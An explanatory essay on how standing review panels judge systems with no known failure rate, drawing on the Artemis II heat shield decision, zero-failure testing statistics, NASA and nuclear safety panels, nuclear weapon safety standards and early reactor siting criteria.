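# How standing review panels judge the risk of systems that have no known failure rate

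## Why some systems have no failure rate, and what a panel judges instead

A standing review panel is a permanent body that reviews a series of cases under one charter. Governments and companies use such panels for technologies that could do great harm and have no known failure rate, such as nuclear weapons, reactors, crewed spacecraft and some AI models. A system has no known failure rate when nobody can tell from observed failures or representative tests how often it fails per use, hour or year. The panel decides or advises on whether the system may go ahead, using written criteria and judgement where an engineer would normally want a probability.

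NASA made a decision of this kind in March 2026. Its Artemis II mission was to send four astronauts around the Moon on the second flight of the Space Launch System rocket (SLS), in an Orion capsule whose heat shield had a known defect. The shield protects the crew during re-entry, and a nearly identical one had lost chunks of material on the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022. NASA chose to keep the shield and change the re-entry path. *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment has moon mission crew barreling toward* (Wattles, 2026) describes how mission managers met for two days to decide whether the rocket, the capsule and the ground systems were ready. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, paused to allow for dissent and heard none. He also declined to give a number for the risk. Before Artemis I, NASA had estimated the chance of losing the Orion capsule at 1 in 125, but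 Honeycutt said of such numbers that he was "not sure we understand what they mean in reality".

NASA calls this meeting a Flight Readiness Review. It is a gate, a point at which work may not continue until a named person or body, the approving authority, has approved it. At this review, the managers who examined the mission also gave the "go", according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026), but teams still had to finish the remaining work before the launch attempt on 1 April. Elsewhere, reviewers only advise. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, reports to Congress and NASA's Administrator on all safety issues at the agency. In February 2026, it judged the plan for the next mission, a Moon landing, too risky and urged NASA to rebalance its objectives, as SpacePolicyOnline reported in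 *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*.

That panel is a standing one. *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (Stahl, 2026) describes a temporary team, led by former director of mission operations Paul Sean Hill, that NASA called in specifically to check its explanation of the heat shield damage. The Flight Readiness Review falls between the two, because NASA has repeated the procedure since the Shuttle years but convenes the managers anew for each mission.

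Neither Hill's team nor the managers thought they had removed the danger. The risk that remains once all safeguards are in place is called residual risk. Howard Hu, the Orion program manager, described some of it in National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, saying that even on the new path the shield might lose some charred material, though less than on Artemis I.

### Why the rate is missing

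The simplest reason a system has no known failure rate is that it is new. SLS had flown only once before Artemis II, so Honeycutt could only compare the mission with other rockets. He told reporters that new rockets have succeeded on their first flights about half the time, and that a programme with regular launches might expect 1 failure in 50 by its second or third launch (Wall, 2026, *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*). The risk for Artemis II was probably between the two, because it flew about three and a half years after the first SLS flight. A range from 1 in 2 to 1 in 50 is an honest estimate, but it is too wide to be much help in judging the risk.

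Borrowing a failure rate from similar systems also assumes that the new system is similar enough to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. They ask whether, and how closely, an automatic landing system resembles a fly-by-wire system. Estimates for new systems can also be badly wrong. NASA's inspector general, whom Wall quotes, found that Shuttle managers believed the risk of losing a crew was 1 in 100 and years later put it at 1 in 10 for the early flights.

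A system can also fly for decades without revealing the rate of the accident that matters, because it is so rare. NASA's models rank micrometeoroids and orbital debris as the largest single risk to human spaceflight. Honeycutt doubted this ranking because the last two disasters had both begun during ascent. But two accidents are very little evidence against a model, and there is almost no other evidence available.

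Tests often can't fill the gap because they don't resemble real use. Orion's life support system was not fully installed when the capsule flew on Artemis I, so NASA learned little from that flight about how the system would keep a crew alive. For the lunar landers, the inspector general complained that NASA was not following the "test like you fly" principle in the uncrewed demonstration flights, as SpacePolicyOnline reported in *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS, Raises Concerns About Crew* (2026). Software has a subtler version of the problem, because a program's reliability always depends on the setting in which it runs. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system fails far more at one site than at another. They knew of no way to use a result from one setting to predict reliability in another.

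Finally, the system a panel reviews may differ from the one engineers tested. NASA changed Orion's re-entry path because the old path had damaged the heat shield, so the record of Artemis I applied only in part. In software, repairing a fault creates a new program, and the repair may introduce a worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in the new version is to run it for a long time without failure.

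### What a clean run of tests can show

Suppose engineers run *n* trials and see no failure. Let *p* be the unknown chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent and *p* stays the same throughout, the chance of a completely clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The useful question is how large *p* could be before a clean run became a one-in-twenty surprise:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Therefore

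*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure, provided they have more than 30 cases. For smaller numbers the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is safer. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for any level of confidence and warns doctors not to conclude that a treatment is harmless because nobody was injured in a small trial.

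After 5,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000. The trials exclude rates above that limit, but few below it. A system that fails on average once in 5,000 uses would still pass all 5,000 trials more than a third of the time. To lower the limit to one in a million, engineers need about 3 million trials without a failure.

Spaceflight never gets near such numbers. At the same level of confidence, one successful SLS flight rules out only failure rates above 95%, and two rule out only those above 78%. To confirm the old figure of 1 in 125 by flights alone, NASA would have to launch and recover about 375 capsules without a loss. Artemis II came home safely on 10 April 2026, and NASA's first inspection found that the heat shield had performed as expected, according to Gizmodo's *So How Did Artemis 2's Heat Shield Hold Up?*. The condition of the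 shield was more informative than one more success. NASA (2026) found it consistent with the ground tests run after Artemis I, which supports the engineers' account of how the material behaves.

The rule gives an upper limit, which people sometimes mistake for an estimate. Drug regulators tell companies to use it for side effects that nobody saw in trials, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make an unseen side effect appear more frequent than it is. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) object that a cautious upper limit can backfire when someone uses it in a further decision. They prefer to state openly what the experts believed before the test (the prior, in Bayesian statistics) and then update it with the results.

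Being candid about missing data does not make up for it. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving a further *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and even odds over a billion hours require a billion hours of observation. An observer who wants confidence in a million hours of operation, but will test for only a thousand, must believe almost from the start that the program can run for a million.

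Aviation requires about this level of reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the expected time to observe one failure on the test bench for a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy of the system would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies side by side would take 114 years. Budgets for such equipment rarely allow more than ten copies.

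Even when programmers fix faults as they find them, testing takes too long to show that a failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which programmers had removed faults one at a time, and extended the trend until the predicted failure rate was low enough. For one program, that meant removing 23 faults, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the rest take much longer to appear. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern while engineers debugged a command and control system. After 40 failures, the time already spent on testing was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

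The formula also rests on assumptions that software often breaks. A mechanical part wears out, so repeated trials of it provide new information. A software fault is present from the start and causes a failure only when the right combination of inputs triggers it, so running the same 5,000 inputs again adds almost nothing. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but software that handles one input correctly may still fail on a similar one. Engineers therefore need test inputs that are representative of real use, including odd combinations that nobody thought of. If the chance of failure also changes during a mission, they must repeat the exercise for each stage, which further increases the amount of testing.

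Building several versions of a program, so that one can cover for another, helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. An input that makes one team's version fail is probably a hard one, so the others are more likely to fail on it too.

The level of reliability that testing can demonstrate varies between systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers could test a system that receives one input a day to their one-in-a-billion target in about 16 months, if each test took a tenth of a second. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed numerical limits that others had read into their earlier paper. They add that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, although this leaves doubt about the simulator and about whatever decides which answers are correct. Their main conclusion from 1993, that engineers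 cannot demonstrate the required reliability of some systems before use, still stands.

### Three questions for a panel

A panel that cannot obtain a failure rate still has something to judge, because "is it safe?" covers several questions: how likely failure is, whether the developer has met conditions written down beforehand, and whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

Reviewers can check whether the conditions are met without knowing how likely failure is. They can confirm that every requirement has a test, that a second team has examined the design, or that engineers have found the cause of an earlier fault. Aviation has worked this way for decades. Johnson and Butler recount in *Design for Validation* that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on digital flight controls, even though the authority's head of avionics conceded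 that it could not fully verify the software. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, likewise prescribes stricter working practices for more critical software, and its drafters admit that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

Even when a system satisfies a condition, the chance of an accident can remain uncertain. If a development method has produced an adequate system in all of *n* past projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it does so again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12. A one-in-twelve chance of falling short is high for an airliner, and few methods have even that much of a record. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were complaining that industry had still gathered little hard evidence on whether the recommended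 practices work. Some engineers they respect reply that assigning probabilities to design faults invites self-delusion, and that it makes more sense to ask for better practices. They may be right about the numbers, but it is hard to argue that one practice is better than another without some claim, however rough, about how often the resulting systems fail.

Even if everyone agreed on the failure rate, a panel would still have to judge whether the risk is worth taking. By Littlewood and Strigini's figures, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Whether 10% is tolerable depends on what the aircraft are for, who bears the danger and what the alternative is. Armed forces often accept less reliable equipment than airlines do, because the sophistication that makes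 it prone to faults also protects its users from an enemy. A moderately dependable surgical robot may be welcome where human surgeons often fail.

NASA's thresholds differ in the same way. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* reports that the threshold for losing a crew on the first two Artemis landings is 1 in 30 from launch to splashdown. For a 210-day commercial flight to the space station, it is 1 in 200. Part of the gap presumably reflects what engineers think they can achieve on the Moon, but somebody also had to decide that a landing justifies the greater danger.

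The argument over Orion's heat shield mixed all three questions. *Artemis II's return to Earth will test Orion's biggest flaw* (Wattles, 2026) quotes two former astronauts who had studied the problem closely. Danny Olivas, who served on an independent review team, called the shield "deviant" but thought NASA understood it well enough to fly. Charlie Camarda, a heat shield specialist, called the plan "crazy" and said the agency had put off a problem it could have solved long before. They disagreed about the engineering, and perhaps also about how much uncertainty a crew should have to accept. A vote of "go" does not separate these two judgments. Littlewood and Strigini argue that when the evidence is insufficient, the approving authority should either refuse the system or openly accept a less demanding target, as a social and political choice about acceptable risk.

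The three American panels below give advice, and somebody else makes that decision. The military's nuclear weapon safety studies and AI developers' internal panels do related work inside the organisations that own the systems.

| Panel | Founded | What it reviews | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | 1957, by statute | Safety of nuclear reactors | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
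| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | After the Apollo 1 fire of 1967 | Safety across NASA's programmes | NASA's leadership |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | 1974 | Genetic engineering experiments, later human gene transfer | Director of the National Institutes of Health |

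## Who sits on the panel and what power it has

Whoever sets up a review panel has to decide whether it will be permanent, where its members will come from, whether anyone must follow its advice, who may read its reports and who does the calculations behind them. The United States has tried many combinations of these choices for reactors and spacecraft, often changing them after an accident or a public dispute.

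### Standing or formed for each case

Space probes that travel too far from the Sun to rely on solar panels often carry plutonium, whose heat a generator turns into electricity. An explosion during launch or an accidental re-entry could scatter the plutonium. From the 1960s until 2019, the US government formed a new panel to review each such launch. Later panels had members from five agencies, including NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency. They examined a safety analysis by the Department of Energy and wrote an evaluation for the White House science office, which approved the launch.

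*Launch Approval Processes for the Space Nuclear Power and Propulsion Enterprise* (Buenconsejo, Lal and colleagues, 2019) used interviews with nearly 60 experts to assess how the review panels had worked. The panel members were competent and did not work on the missions they reviewed, and some of their questions led to design changes. After they examined Cassini, a probe bound for Saturn, the Department of Energy promised to make its plutonium modules more resistant to heat and stress. But the membership changed between missions, so it was hard to retain what earlier reviewers had learned. Analysts also treated each mission as though nobody had launched plutonium before. Approval took more than six years on average and, with emergency planning, cost about $40 million.

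A permanent panel can keep its experience and apply the same standard from one case to the next, but it can also grow attached to its earlier approvals and to the people whose work it reviews. A panel formed for one case starts without those attachments, and its organisers can choose specialists for the problem at hand. Buenconsejo and colleagues raised a more practical concern about permanent panels. The country was launching fewer than two plutonium-powered missions a decade, so members might leave their agencies before they could use what they had learned.

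President Trump nevertheless created a standing board in August 2019 through memorandum NSPM-20, *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*. Seven agencies supply the members of this Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board. *Overview of the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board Playbook* (Helton, Garman and colleagues) describes a compromise between the two models. The board is permanent and has no chair, but it forms a smaller review group, with a chair, for each mission. The board looks after the procedures and the lessons of past reviews, while each group can have the mix of skills its mission needs. No mission had yet been through the whole process when Helton and colleagues wrote.

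Under the 2019 memorandum, the board must review every federal launch of a reactor, so it may soon have more to do. Only one American reactor has flown in space, in 1965, but NASA now plans to launch another by 2028 and to have one ready for the Moon by 2030, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Releases Space Nuclear Initiative*. In April, the White House (2026) also told agencies to look for "efficiencies" in safety analysis and launch approval, such as sharing one analysis among several missions. That could end some of the repetition that Buenconsejo and colleagues criticised, but reviewers working towards a fixed launch date may also feel pressure to ask for less.

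### Inside or outside the organisation

Panel members who work for the organisation they review know how it works, and they can find documents and people that an outsider might never hear of. They also depend on their employer for pay and promotion. Many panels include insiders despite this, among them the military's nuclear weapon safety groups and the internal bodies of AI developers. Outsiders are freer to object, but they may learn of a problem only if someone chooses to tell them.

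The loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its seven crew in February 2003 led to a more precise account of what independence requires. NASA already had safety staff inside the shuttle programme. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called their work "silent safety", because budget cuts had left them short of people, independence and authority. They often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

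The board argued that the shuttle programme's incentives favoured granting waivers, which are recorded permissions to proceed although a requirement is not met. The programme had to keep to a budget and a launch schedule, but it also controlled the technical requirements and the waivers to them. When a part fell short, refusing a waiver caused a delay that the same managers would have to explain. Even an honest manager could therefore find the case for a waiver more convincing than it was. Board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins," as recorded by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick.

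The board therefore wanted an independent technical authority with complete control over specifications, requirements and waivers, according to the executive summary that Spaceflight Now published. It would also decide which unexpected events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

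The proposed authority would have been part of NASA but independent of the shuttle programme, so it could have employed engineers who knew the shuttle well without making them answer for a late launch. This separation addresses the problem of waivers well, but it protects less fully against pressure from the top, since NASA's Administrator would still have been responsible for both the authority and the programme. Officials who don't have to answer for delays may also refuse waivers that they ought to grant. NASA later divided the role among engineering, safety and medical officials who report outside the programme's chain of command.

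The space nuclear board applies the same principle. Its members work for agencies that may sponsor the launch, but Helton and colleagues say members should come from a part of the agency with no conflict of interest.

### Experts or lay members

A panel of experts is easiest to justify when its members have to check calculations or judge whether a test resembles real use. The 2019 memorandum accordingly asks agencies to send "technically qualified personnel" to the space nuclear board. But a reactor physicist has no more authority than the people who live near the reactor on whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

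The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee began as a group of scientists. In 1978, the government added more members from fields such as law, ethics and public health. The National Institutes of Health also required each local biosafety committee to have at least two members with no other tie to the institution, to represent the surrounding community.

Lay members can ask why the work is worth doing and may notice an assumption that everyone in the field shares. But they can't easily tell whether an expert's answer is right. If they defer to the experts, their presence makes a technical decision look more democratic than it is. An all-expert panel avoids this problem if it sticks to the technical questions and lets someone who answers to the public decide whether the risk is worth taking.

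### Advice or veto, secret or published

A panel with a veto can stop a project against the wishes of the people running it, while an advisory panel has to persuade them. An advisory panel's influence therefore depends largely on who else can read its advice, as the Atomic Energy Commission discovered in the 1950s. The Commission both promoted and licensed civilian nuclear power. In 1956, a consortium led by the electricity company Detroit Edison asked for permission to build a fast reactor, later named after Enrico Fermi, on Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. Fast reactors lack the material that slows neutrons in ordinary reactors, and they can produce more fuel than they use. Engineers had little experience with the design, and a small experimental fast reactor in Idaho had partly melted the year before.

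*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of nuclear regulation, devotes a chapter to the dispute that followed. In June 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which then had no basis in statute, wrote to the Commission that there was not enough information to be confident that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The committee did not call the reactor unsafe, but it wanted a larger programme of experiments.

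The Commission kept the letter confidential and issued a construction permit in August. It reasoned that the company could settle the open questions during construction, because the reactor would need a separate licence to operate. Congress knew of the committee's doubts only because Commissioner Thomas Murray had mentioned them in testimony. Labour unions challenged the permit, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld it. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the momentum would be on its side and not the public's. This is a serious weakness in any review with several stages, because refusal is much more expensive at the later stages, even though they may have the strictest conditions.

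Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957, before the court had ruled. The act is better known for limiting the nuclear industry's liability after an accident, but it also gave the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) a basis in statute, told it to review reactor licence applications and required its reports to be published. The committee cited the amended law that November in *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)*, a letter reporting on a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio. The NRC's *ACRS 1964 Letter Reports* lists a later report on the Fermi plant.

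Under the act, the Commission could still overrule the committee, but the public would now find out if it did.

In October 1966, a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of coolant in the Fermi reactor, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. Nobody was hurt, and the containment building worked. The piece came from a lining that the designers had added as protection in case of a meltdown, so a safety feature had caused the kind of damage it was there to contain. The committee had complained that people knew too little about how the reactor would behave. It had not predicted this accident, so the accident lends its complaint some support but doesn't prove it right. The plant ran again from 1970 and closed in 1972.

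Publication also has drawbacks. Some cases involve military or commercial secrets. Buenconsejo and colleagues recount that the same committee met behind closed doors when it reviewed the space reactor that flew in 1965. Panels that publish everything can lose informants. Keith Cowing, a former NASA employee who ran the website NASA Watch (2003), pointed out that NASA's safety panel could not take confidential reports from whistleblowers because its records were public.

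That panel, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, also shows how little publicity may achieve. Its annual report of March 2003, finished before the Columbia accident, repeated an earlier call for a crew escape system. The House Science Committee Democrats' *NASA Needs to Heed ASAP's Call for a Shuttle Crew Escape System* (2003) quotes the panel's statement that the shuttle programme "has not committed" to one. Like the reactor committee, the panel had a basis in statute and published its advice. But no licence depended on its report, and the shuttle could fly whether or not anyone answered it.

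In September 2003, all nine panel members and both consultants resigned. FlightGlobal reported that the Columbia investigators and Congress had criticised the panel's lack of influence, and that its chair, Shirley McCarty, wanted to give NASA and Congress the freedom to reshape it. *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003) reports that some members complained that NASA had not taken their concerns about the shuttle seriously enough. *Former ASAP members criticize shuttle funding* (2003) reports that a dozen former members claimed the next month that NASA had dismissed or forced out colleagues who argued with it about shuttle safety.

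The resignations drew attention, and NASA began to review the panel's charter. But members can resign only once, and nobody does the panel's work until their replacements arrive.

### Who does the analysis

A panel with its own analysts can check an applicant's figures and look for accidents that the applicant missed, but it costs more and may repeat work that others have done competently. The 2019 memorandum sets up the less expensive kind of panel. The space nuclear board may identify gaps and recommend more analysis, but it "is not tasked with repeating or conducting its own analysis".

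Some evidence supports this choice. Buenconsejo and colleagues found that in recent missions, the environmental study, the Department of Energy's safety analysis and the panel's evaluation produced similar estimates of the risk to public health. They suspected that much of the work was redundant. They may be right, but three estimates can also agree because they share the same models and mistakes.

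Reviewers can find important gaps in the evidence without a laboratory of their own, but they need somebody willing to run the tests they ask for. In 1997, a Delta II rocket exploded and dropped burning solid propellant on its launch site. It carried no plutonium, but the people who reviewed nuclear launches realised they had no test data on what such a fire would do to a plutonium generator. Engineers then ran the tests, and later missions used the results. The old launch panel had more influence than its formal role suggested. Some members thought they were only asking questions, but NASA and the Department of Energy treated the questions as commands because the panel's evaluation went to the White House.

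### Objections to strong outside panels

Project managers often complain that outsiders know too little about a system to overrule the people who built it. Independent experts are hard to find in a small field, because almost everyone with the right knowledge has worked for the applicant or hopes to. It helps to recruit from parts of the same organisation that have no conflict of interest, and to involve the panel early. The 2019 memorandum requires the space nuclear board to start work once a mission has a conceptual design. Starting early gives members time to learn about the system, but they may also come to see the design as partly their own.

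The best-supported objection is that reviews cause delay. The old panel's reviews lasted nearly four years on average, and a probe that misses its launch window may have to wait a long time for the planets to line up again. In 2017, the Department of Energy proposed to analyse only the differences between the Mars 2020 mission and a similar one from 2011. The panel objected and warned that it might not finish its review in time for the launch. There was no formal procedure for settling the dispute, so the panel, though only advisory, could threaten a delay that would have almost the same effect as a veto.

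Buenconsejo and colleagues traced much of the delay to the lack of a rule for when the analysis was sufficient, so analysts carried on until the money ran out. A weaker panel might therefore not have been quicker. They suggested written criteria, a charter defining the panel's role and a procedure for resolving disagreements. These would save time without making it easier to ignore a sound objection.

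A strong panel may also blur responsibility. Managers can treat safety as the panel's job, while the panel assumes that managers would never submit something dangerous. Buenconsejo and colleagues listed "political top cover" among the benefits of White House approval, meaning that somebody more senior would share the blame. The usual remedy is to name one person who decides. Under the 2019 memorandum, the head of the sponsoring agency authorises federal launches in the middle tier of risk, after considering the board's findings. The most hazardous launches need the President's authorisation, which the director of the White House science office can normally give.

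The Columbia investigators preferred to separate responsibility for requirements from responsibility for cost and schedule. This works as long as everyone knows who makes which decisions. A programme manager may still complain about answering for a launch date that someone else can move, but the arrangement is meant to give someone else that power.

### Signs that a panel lacks real power

The changes a panel brings about are a better guide to its power than the record of decisions, which is easy to misread. When Buenconsejo and colleagues wrote, the White House had never refused a nuclear launch. That could mean that the reviews were a formality, or that engineers had fixed the problems before anyone had to refuse. The promised improvements to the plutonium modules suggest that the old launch panel had some influence, whereas the shuttle panel had to keep asking for its escape system.

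Officials who had taken part in two of the White House approvals told Buenconsejo and colleagues that the review took less than a week and that everyone knew the outcome beforehand. The spacecraft was nearly ready to launch by then, so even a well-founded doubt would have had little chance of changing the decision.

A panel is also weak if the people it reviews control its money or its membership. After the resignations of 2003, NASA's new charter for the safety panel left the panel's budget, about $555,000 a year, with NASA's own safety office. The charter expired after two years unless the Administrator, whom the panel advised, chose to renew it. The space nuclear board has a similar weakness, because the head of the agency sponsoring a launch helps set the terms of the review. The agency head can also restrict members' participation on national security grounds after consulting the President's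 national security adviser.

Even when a panel is established by law, only the features the law specifies are protected. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reduce the reactor safeguards committee's personnel and functions to the minimum required by law.

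## Criteria that can be judged without a probability

When nobody can state a system's failure rate, panels use qualitative criteria: conditions for approval that a reviewer can judge met or unmet without naming a probability. Engineers and regulators have developed roughly five kinds. Most still rely on an estimate of likelihood, often implied by a word such as "credible" or "practicable", and that estimate is usually where they fail.

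### Forbidden outcomes with required barriers

Some criteria name an outcome that must never happen and require barriers against it. The US armed forces judge nuclear weapons this way. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) contains four standards, which require the military to:

1. prevent weapons that are in accidents, or that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear yield;
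2. prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without proper orders;
3. prevent inadvertent arming, launch or release in all normal conditions and all "credible" abnormal ones;
4. ensure adequate security.

An older edition of the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) began every standard with the words "There shall be positive measures". Positive measures are design features, physical safeguards and procedures meant expressly to keep weapons safe, secure and under control. One example is a switch that stays open until it receives the right code. Another is the rule that at least two authorised people, able to recognise a wrong step in the task, must be present whenever anyone works on a weapon.

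A reviewer applies the standards by looking for routes to the forbidden outcome and asking what blocks each one. If a bomber catches fire, for example, heat may damage the electronics that keep current away from the detonators. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) describes how engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, guard against this. A barrier called a stronglink keeps electrical energy from the detonators unless it receives a signal that no accident should be able to imitate. Another part, the weaklink, permanently disables the weapon before the stronglink can fail. To find the routes, the engineers start with the smallest assembly that could be dangerous and add one part at a time, asking at each step what energy could now reach the explosives.

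This doesn't require knowing how often bombers catch fire, but the list of routes must be complete, and the barriers must not all fail for the same reason. The Department of Defense defines "preventing" an event as minimising the possibility of it, without absolute assurance. A system that falls short of a standard may also stay in service if the military adds positive measures that allow it to operate safely. Both provisions are reasonable, since no barrier is perfect and the military can't always withdraw a weapon at once, but they make it hard to say exactly what would breach the standard.

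The standards also cover only the outcomes they name. In 1966, an American bomber broke up over Palomares, Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. There was no nuclear yield, so the weapons met the first standard.

Besides the four standards, the Department of Defense sets numerical requirements for warhead design. The chance that a warhead's own faults cause a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or 1 in a million per accident. Between launch and the final arming signal, the limit is 1 in 10,000. If the conventional explosive goes off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT must not exceed 1 in a million, and the design must meet this limit without a separate safety device.

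Engineers can't demonstrate these numbers by testing. Brewer calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give 50% confidence that one safety subsystem fails no more than once in 1,000 times, and only for one set of conditions. This follows from the earlier formula for clean runs, since 0.999 multiplied by itself 693 times is about 0.5. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 3,000 tests. Engineers would have to observe nearly 700 million warhead lifetimes to check the one-in-a-billion requirement directly, even at 50% confidence.

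They reach the small numbers by multiplication instead. Sandia's engineers credit each of three safety subsystems with a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. Two of them are meant to work in accidents, which gives

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

and the third, for normal conditions, brings the total to 10⁻⁹. The multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. Suppose that a flawed material, used in both accident barriers, disables the pair in 1 accident out of 10,000. The chance that both fail is then about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the limit, although each barrier may look excellent in its own tests.

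Brewer writes that Sandia "asserts" that its weapons meet the requirements, based on physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. A separate department, with its own funding and managers, then challenges the assertion. Its members can ask qualitative questions about whether the designers know which properties a barrier depends on, whether a factory can reproduce those properties, and whether anyone can verify them in the finished part. The numerical requirement is not a measured failure rate, but it is still useful because designers have to build more than one barrier to meet it and defend the claim that the barriers are independent.

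### A bounding accident

The people who reviewed the first American reactors took a different approach. They chose the worst accident they thought worth considering and asked whether the public would be safe if it happened. At first they relied on distance. In 1950, the committee that later became the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was worried about the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that evidence of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would have dispelled its concerns. General Electric, which ran the site, had too little operating experience and computing power to provide any. In the same year, the committee proposed a rule that required only the power of the reactor:

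*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

*R* is the radius in miles of a zone in which nobody may live, and *P* is the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts. A large modern reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, or 3,000,000 kilowatts. The square root of that is about 1,732, and one hundredth of this gives an exclusion distance of about 17 miles. The formula treats the danger as proportional to power and as falling with the square of the distance. The area of the zone is therefore proportional to the power, and for this reactor it would be about 940 square miles, nearly the size of Luxembourg.

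Two people with a map and a calculator would always agree on whether a site met the rule. The rule worked for government reactors on remote land, but power companies wanted to build near their customers and could not empty 940 square miles to do so. Engineers proposed a gas-tight containment building to hold whatever escaped from the reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission came to accept the argument that most of the distance was unnecessary if the building worked. The Commission's draft table of distances, *Calculation of Bench Mark Areas and Distances*, gives a 1,500-megawatt reactor an exclusion distance of 0.70 miles, compared with about 12 miles under the 1950 rule. It still requires such a reactor to be 17.7 miles from the nearest city.

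Reviewers then decided that the building should be able to withstand the maximum credible accident. *Petition for Rule Making Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019) explains this as the accident that would expose the surrounding public to at least as much radiation as any other credible accident. It usually meant that much of the core melted while the containment building stayed intact and leaked no faster than its design allowed. In the Commission's draft table, all of the noble gases, half of the halogens (which include radioactive iodine) and 1% of the solid fission products reach the air inside the building. A reviewer calculates how much of this would leak and what dose someone at the site boundary would receive. The rule that the Commission adopted in 1962 limited the dose from two hours at the boundary to 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid.

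Parillo, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who was petitioning the agency as an individual, calls the thyroid limit "somewhat arbitrary". A limit based on the radiation standards of the time would have been about 150 rem. He also notes that the 1962 rule did not conflict with the sites the Commission had already approved. The rule therefore couldn't be used to show that any of those approvals was a mistake.

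The criterion contains no probability, but reviewers need at least a rough one to decide what is "credible". In a 1959 report that Parillo quotes, Commission staff complained that applicants' estimates of the accident varied widely, mainly because of "different engineering judgments". The Commission collected responses to its draft rule in *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961). Researchers at the University of Michigan Law School wrote that it was hard to see how anyone could identify a "maximum believable accident" precisely, and that smaller, likelier accidents seemed more important for test reactors. The electricity company Consolidated Edison disagreed and called the attempt to set limits for such an accident the best feature of the draft.

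In its letter *Reactor Site Criteria* (1960), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the Commission that numerical limits were premature, especially in federal regulations. In a draft of its own criteria, the committee dealt with the uncertainty by assuming the largest release unless the applicant could show good reason to use a smaller one.

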